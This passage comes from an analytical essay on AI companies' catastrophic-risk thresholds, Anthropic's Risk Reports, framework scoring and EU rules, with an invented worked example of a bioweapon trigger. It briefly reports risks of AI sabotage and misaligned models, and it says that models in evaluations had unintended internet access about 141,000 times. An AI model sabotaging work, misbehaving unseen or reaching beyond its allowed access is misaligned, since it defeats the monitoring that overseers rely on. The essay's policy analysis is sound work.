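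Anthropic gave reasons for the last two changes. Readers had pointed out that the February wording was ambiguous. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. It explained that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and that it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because this reasoning is public, a critic can object that AI systems doing most of the research would be dangerous even at a steady pace, and Anthropic could answer that it has a separate threshold for unreliable AI systems in high-stakes settings.

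The February rewrite is harder to assess. Two weeks before it, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the lower research threshold, but that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The rewrite then removed that threshold. The timing proves little, since Karnofsky says he had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year. Anthropic's general argument for the rewrite was that one company's safeguards do little good if its competitors go ahead without them.

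In the break-even formula, that is a claim about e, the share of the harm that safeguards remove. It would justify a looser rule even if Anthropic considered the danger as great as before. But a company might also drop a threshold because it now thinks the ability is less dangerous, which would lower p, or because the safeguards have turned out to cost more, which would raise K. Someone who suspects that p is the reason should ask for evidence about the danger, while someone who thinks it is e should ask governments to bind the competitors too. Anthropic's log of changes describes the February version only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons.

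The clearest example in the critics' favor is that Anthropic's new policy drops radiological and nuclear weapons without explaining why. GovAI could only guess that Anthropic now thinks these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. If that is right, Anthropic made a risk estimate, acted on it and left it out of the policy. The explanation could have been short. For example, Anthropic may think that a device that scatters radioactive material would do too little damage to count as a catastrophe, or that a model's advice adds little because the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material. An expert who could refute one of these claims might accept the other.

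Cohere, a smaller developer, left out the same two categories and explained why. According to Stelling and colleagues, it said that research on how likely these abilities are to arise and cause harm is immature and often lacks a clear account of the threat. That is a poor argument, because weak evidence about a danger isn't evidence that the danger is small. But readers can see the flaw because Cohere gave its reason, whereas they can't assess the reasoning behind an unexplained deletion.

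Other companies have made similar changes. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once referred to a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version still referred to a substantial acceleration, but only over "historical rates". xAI's draft policy of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August did not. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. Stelling and colleagues could point this out only because the draft had stated the thresholds. Definite capability triggers therefore made the company's change of mind visible without a risk estimate.

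### What twelve companies say about acceptable risk

These examples might be unusual, so it helps to look across the industry. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the process. They based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a company received 0% if its framework didn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgment, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% for increasingly complete treatment. One researcher scored each area, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

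The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and the rest under 10%. Most described in words the kind of outcome they wanted to prevent, and Meta did this best, but none combined the severity of a harm with a probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, doesn't specify how likely such harm would have to be before OpenAI refused to proceed. No company explained how it chose the risk it would accept, or justified its thresholds by showing that the matching safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated level.

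Some companies state L in the break-even formula, none states p, and hardly any gives a testable figure for e. No company scored above 10% on measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past its filters. Omitting e is the hardest to excuse, because companies can run the attacks themselves.

The scores have some limitations. Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies had published, so a company with careful private reasoning would look the same as one with none. They checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and they acknowledge that reasonable people might score some passages differently. SaferAI advocates explicit limits on risk, so its criteria reward them. It also helped write the framework of G42, which came third among the twelve companies. The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which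 predates the company's Risk Reports. None of this affects the finding that no framework gave a probability, which anyone can confirm by reading them.

The study also gives defenders of triggers some support. Even with the best practices combined, risk analysis scored lowest of all the areas, at 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies haven't adopted governance methods that already exist, whereas good methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, some probabilities are missing because nobody knows how to produce them.

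### What the defenders can answer

The best answer to the break-even argument is that a trigger commits a developer only to a minimum probability. The developer in the example has to believe that the probability is above 0.1%, but it needn't decide between 0.2% and 20%. People whose estimates differ a hundredfold can therefore support the same rule, and for the largest harms almost everyone can. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.001%. The highest estimate among the bottom quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters, 0.005%, is still five times that, though it covers every human-caused epidemic and the part due to one model would be smaller.

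Critics can argue that a trigger still implies a point estimate. A developer that adds safeguards above a line and does without them below it seems to believe that the probability is over 0.1% on one side and under 0.1% on the other, so it must be about 0.1% at the line. In practice, developers can usually avoid making this estimate because models improve in jumps. A company may consider one model safe and its successor dangerous, and it can then draw the line anywhere between them. It may also deliberately set the line early to leave time for building safeguards.

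The inequality doesn't help, though, when the break-even probability lies within the range of serious disagreement. The middle half of the same forecasters' estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, which includes 0.1%. If experts disagreed that much about the probability of a $100 billion harm, a developer that set a trigger would be siding with one group of them against another, and it should say so.

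Defenders also point out that numerical estimates contain hidden judgments. The break-even formula puts a price on human lives and treats a dollar of certain cost as equal to a dollar of expected loss from catastrophe, and many people would reject both. A figure can also look more certain than it is. In March 2025 Anthropic put average progress between 2018 and 2024 at 35-fold a year, which made its higher research threshold about a thousandfold increase in one year. It had multiplied 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training, and a footnote described the last as an "informal estimate". If that factor were 2, the threshold would be a 550-fold increase, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold.

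SaferAI's scores have the same weakness. SaferAI and another rater, AI Lab Watch, both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but SaferAI gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap to the raters choosing to measure different things.

These are fair warnings against trusting a number for its own sake, but they give little support to a developer that publishes neither a number nor a reason. Anthropic's footnote lets a reader find the weak point in its thousandfold figure. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so Meta can see why it scored 21% and object. Feynman could likewise challenge the Shuttle managers' figure because they had stated one.

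A risk judgment explained in words can be open to much of the same scrutiny as a numerical estimate. In May 2025, the month it switched on its stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It gave no figures, but it explained that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that this was likelier to happen through a way around the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Someone suspicious of the timing can challenge that argument at several points, for instance by asking what would happen if one insider sold a copy to a criminal group.

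Written reasons are less useful for comparing hazards, and here the critics have a point against triggers as such. A weapons threshold describes what a novice can make, while an AI research threshold describes how fast progress is going. Even if a company explains both well, nobody can tell whether it is equally strict about them without converting both to a common measure, and the obvious one is expected harm. Rough estimates can be enough. If each is accurate to within a factor of three, their ratio is off by at most a factor of nine, so the tenfold gap between the weapons and hacking triggers in the example would be just detectable, and a hundredfold gap would be obvious. A company that claims its triggers treat hazards alike needs at least a rough estimate of expected harm for each.

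## Combining triggers with stated risk reasoning

A company can use rough estimates of expected harm to compare its triggers without letting the estimates decide each release. Koessler and colleagues proposed such an arrangement in 2024, in which developers would use risk estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds and would then rely mostly on tests of what each model can do.

### Estimates that help set the line

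A developer would first set a risk threshold and build risk models like SaferAI's for cyberattacks. It would then use the models to look for the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the risk threshold, and set the capability threshold there. It would also use them to look for safeguards that would bring the risk back down. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to judge whether power plants need a new kind of protection.

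Nobody can build complete risk models for a technology with so many uses, so Koessler and her co-authors suggest starting with a few important scenarios. Developers could learn from near misses and small-scale harms, and could vary each assumption to see how much it matters. Jackson and colleagues found that companies' hacking thresholds were only weakly connected to evidence. They propose modeling risk with *Bayesian networks*, which link uncertain quantities so that evidence about one also changes the estimates of the others. In their phishing case study, new data on how often people fall for AI-written messages could change the estimated losses.

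Koessler and colleagues see advantages in setting thresholds this way. A limit on risk concerns harm to society, whereas a worrying capability may turn out to be harmless. A company can easily publish a risk estimate and ignore it, but the estimate is harder to ignore once it has helped set a threshold. Koessler and colleagues still want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because they considered evaluation results much less uncertain than risk estimates. That was reasonable in 2024, though METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that some evaluations are now very uncertain too.

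Under the proposal, risk estimates inform decisions but don't determine them. A company setting a capability threshold would weigh the estimates alongside expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as having several layers of protection. It could keep a threshold that seems too lax given the estimates if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. Before a release, an estimate above the risk limit might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release. It might also lead to more tests with outside evaluators. Checking estimates before release guards against capability thresholds that were wrong from the start or have gone out of date.

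The weak point is that a company is allowed to set aside an estimate it distrusts. Estimates of catastrophic risk are so uncertain that it can nearly always find a defensible reason to do so. This is safe only if the company has to publish its reasons, so that others can check whether it distrusts high estimates more often than low ones.

Koessler and her co-authors would give risk estimates a more direct role once the estimates are more reliable, but they do not say how reliable the estimates must be. Estimates will probably become reliable enough for cybercrime first, and may not become so for loss of control before the decisions that matter.

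Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the limit, but regulators disagree widely. Across industries and countries, the yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Many industries use two limits. Above the upper limit, nobody may go ahead. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Using two limits suits AI fairly well, since the range of an uncertain estimate will often include values on both sides of a single limit, leaving the company to interpret the result.

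### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are the fullest public attempt by a developer to explain its risk judgments alongside capability thresholds. The July 2026 version of its policy requires Anthropic to describe how its models could contribute to each type of catastrophe, what tests show about their abilities and behavior, and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic must also assess the remaining risk, say whether it thinks a model has crossed a capability threshold, and disclose where its safeguards have departed from those described in the previous report.

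The policy separates the risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does from the risk Anthropic adds to what its competitors already create. If the company judges the industry's risk to be high but goes ahead partly because it would add little, it has to explain what it knows about its competitors. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's independent oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it.

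Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first such report, came out in February 2026 and rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated sabotage by AI systems, and help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated help with new types of these weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gave no probabilities. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, because continuing to develop AI kept it in a position to do useful things.

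METR then reviewed the section on automated research, and says Anthropic gave it non-public material for the review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. This finding was about the argument and doesn't mean the reviewers thought the risk was high. But they could hardly have reached it if Anthropic had only stated that the model was below a threshold.

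In its second report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's critical reading, the company thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Anthropic also structured its assessment like a numerical estimate, but with words instead of numbers. It split the risk into the probability of a harmful act, the harm if one occurred, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

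Anthropic also disclosed a lapse in its bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on these chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. In February, Anthropic had listed the filters among the protections behind its "very low but not negligible" risk rating for known weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap and has now raised that rating. The post also says the rating for automated research "stays" at low, but the February summary put it at very low, so it may have risen too.

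The lapse is a good argument for written reasoning, because readers could see which part of the February assessment had been wrong. It is also a reason not to let a company assess itself, since an outside reviewer who tested the filters on every route to the model might have found the gap months earlier.

The rules on outside review leave Anthropic considerable room. A review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable", meaning it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version is cut so heavily that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the responsible officer, the board or the Trust decides whether the cuts are that heavy. Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review, though it had not done so for the August report. A reviewer sees almost everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and has about 30 days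 to publish an assessment.

Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, which ought to make these reviews more likely. But it based the announcement on the models and progress it expected, whereas the review rule applies when a particular model crosses the threshold. The company could therefore claim to have met the threshold without having any highly capable model. Its next report is due by mid-February 2027 and should show how the company interprets the rule.

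### What the EU asks for

In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that advanced AI developers publish a risk report at least every six months. The European Union already asks for something similar in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies sign it voluntarily, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models.

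Signatories must divide each major type of risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier their model has not yet reached. They may add other criteria, such as how a model tends to behave and estimates of the risk. Up to this point, the Code follows the same approach as capability triggers.

Signatories must also explain how their tiers keep the risk acceptable, and must leave a safety margin for what they don't know. They must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate". The Code sets no maximum probability.

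Koessler and her co-authors would have companies choose a risk limit first and use it to help set the thresholds. The Code lets a company choose its tiers first and justify them afterward, which makes it easier to fit the justification to the tiers. Still, the duty to justify the tiers answers the critics' main complaint about unexplained triggers. The public may benefit less than regulators, because companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office but may publish only summaries.

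### A trigger with its reasons attached

Neither Risk Reports nor the Code includes an example of a single well-documented trigger. The table gives one for the case of a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. All its figures are invented, and it uses the earlier illustrative limit of 0.01 percentage points of added yearly risk.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Line | Novices attempt a set of laboratory tasks, half of them with the unfiltered model. The model counts as over the line unless the trial shows, with 95% confidence, that it raises the success rate by less than ten percentage points. |
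| Chain of harm | A novice plans an attack, acquires material, grows the agent, prepares it and releases it. The model helps in the laboratory. |
| Attempts by novices | One every 20 years to one every two years |
| Share of the laboratory gain that carries over to a finished weapon | 1% to 10% |
| Chance that a finished weapon kills a thousand people | 10% to 50% |
| Added yearly risk at the line | 0.0005% to 0.25% |
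| Observation that moves the line | Two serious attempts by novices within a year |
| Review date | 30 June 2027. If nobody has renewed the trigger by then, every new model needs the safeguards. |

The two ends of the risk range come from multiplying all the low assumptions and all the high ones by the ten-point gain:

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000005

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025

The geometric midpoint of that range is about 0.011%, roughly the limit, which is why the line is at ten points and not at two or fifty. The formula leaves out filters because it is used to decide whether the model needs them.

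A reader can now dispute particular entries. A biologist may think the 10% carry-over is too high, since a real attacker has to buy the materials and complete the whole chain. A cautious regulator may object that, at the top of the range, the line allows 25 times the limit. To keep even the top of the range within the limit, the developer would have to lower the line to 0.4 points. No feasible trial could detect so small a gain, so in practice every model would need filters. Choosing the middle of the range therefore means accepting some danger to avoid burdening harmless models, a choice nobody would see in a plain trigger.

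The wording of a threshold also matters. Jackson and colleagues quote a hacking threshold from the AI company Magic, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Those details are specific, but the threshold then refers vaguely to a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. A figure of ten points leaves less to dispute once the results are in.

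By this standard, the mid-2025 models in Active Site's laboratory trial would have been just over the threshold, because the trial's range extended to a gain of about eleven points. If a model gave no help, a trial with about 100 people in each group would usually be enough to rule out a gain of ten points. If the true gain were five points, each group would need about 500 people. A developer that wants to avoid filters therefore has a reason to pay for a better trial.

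Such trials are slow, so the developer also needs a quicker signal for when to begin one. Automatically graded question sets would provide it. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that they made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. After a high score, the developer could be required to use temporary filters until the trial is complete, much as planners who use adaptive pathways prepare an action before they need it.

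Under the middle assumption, novices make about one attempt every six years, and the chance of two in a single year is about 1%. Two attempts in a year would be strong evidence that the assumption is too low. If the developer raised it to one attempt a year, the line would fall to 1.4 points. Trials couldn't reliably detect a difference that small either, so the developer would have to put filters on every model.

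In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse, including biological misuse, that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attempts are. To estimate that rate, a public body would need every developer to report every serious case, using the same definition of "serious".

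### Biased lines, self-assessment and false precision

The most serious objection is that a developer under pressure could skew the line instead of the test result. In the example, halving all three middle assumptions would raise the line from about nine points to about 72, which hardly any model would ever cross. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no one person controls the overall estimate. This would help most if the assessors submitted their estimates before anyone had tested the model.

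A company can also rewrite a threshold after a model crosses it. thezvi expects AI companies to do this, or find another way around the threshold, when the model seems harmless. Anthropic, for example, has changed the wording of its threshold for new types of weapon, which now concerns only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and thezvi worries that this overlooks other routes. A company with a documented trigger could still rewrite it, but would have to say which assumption had changed, and outsiders could ask what evidence had changed it.

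Writing more down does less to fix self-assessment, because readers can check whether a report's conclusions follow from the stated facts but usually not whether the facts are true. GovAI complains that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework" until outside review becomes routine. In its August report, Anthropic relied partly on its ability to notice misbehaving models, but thezvi points out that models in its evaluations had unintended internet access about 141,000 times. The company found out only when it searched its records after the trouble at OpenAI.

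Outside reviewers can check the facts if they have access to the systems, and a documented trigger makes it easier to divide the work among them. A biologist could examine how well laboratory results carry over to real conditions while security experts test the filters. Anthropic's policy already lets different reviewers take different sections. Someone would still have to judge the whole report, because each section could be sound while the report missed a danger that none of them covers.

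People may also treat a published range as fact. Journalists would probably quote the middle figure of 0.01%, and a company could cite it as proof that its model is safe. But the true risk could fall outside the range, which covers only novices using one kind of help and leaves out skilled attackers and accidents.

US regulators of rocket launches once faced a similar question about what a limit covers. They set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If the limit of 0.01 percentage points has to cover three equally dangerous routes to an epidemic, the novice route gets only a third of it, and the line in the example drops from about nine points to three. A published range should therefore come with a list of the dangers it includes.

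Describing risk in words avoids false precision but tells readers less. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much riskier "low" is than "very low but not negligible", or whether the August change meant the estimated risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. A wide range with its assumptions stated seems better than a single figure or an adjective, provided the company also publishes how much the individual assessors disagreed.

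The review date is a chance to check the assessors' accuracy. By June 2027 there could be new counts of attempts and new trial results to compare with their ranges, though the true risk of an epidemic will still be unknown. If the ranges contained those results about as often as the assessors had predicted, a developer would have some reason to give their other estimates more weight.
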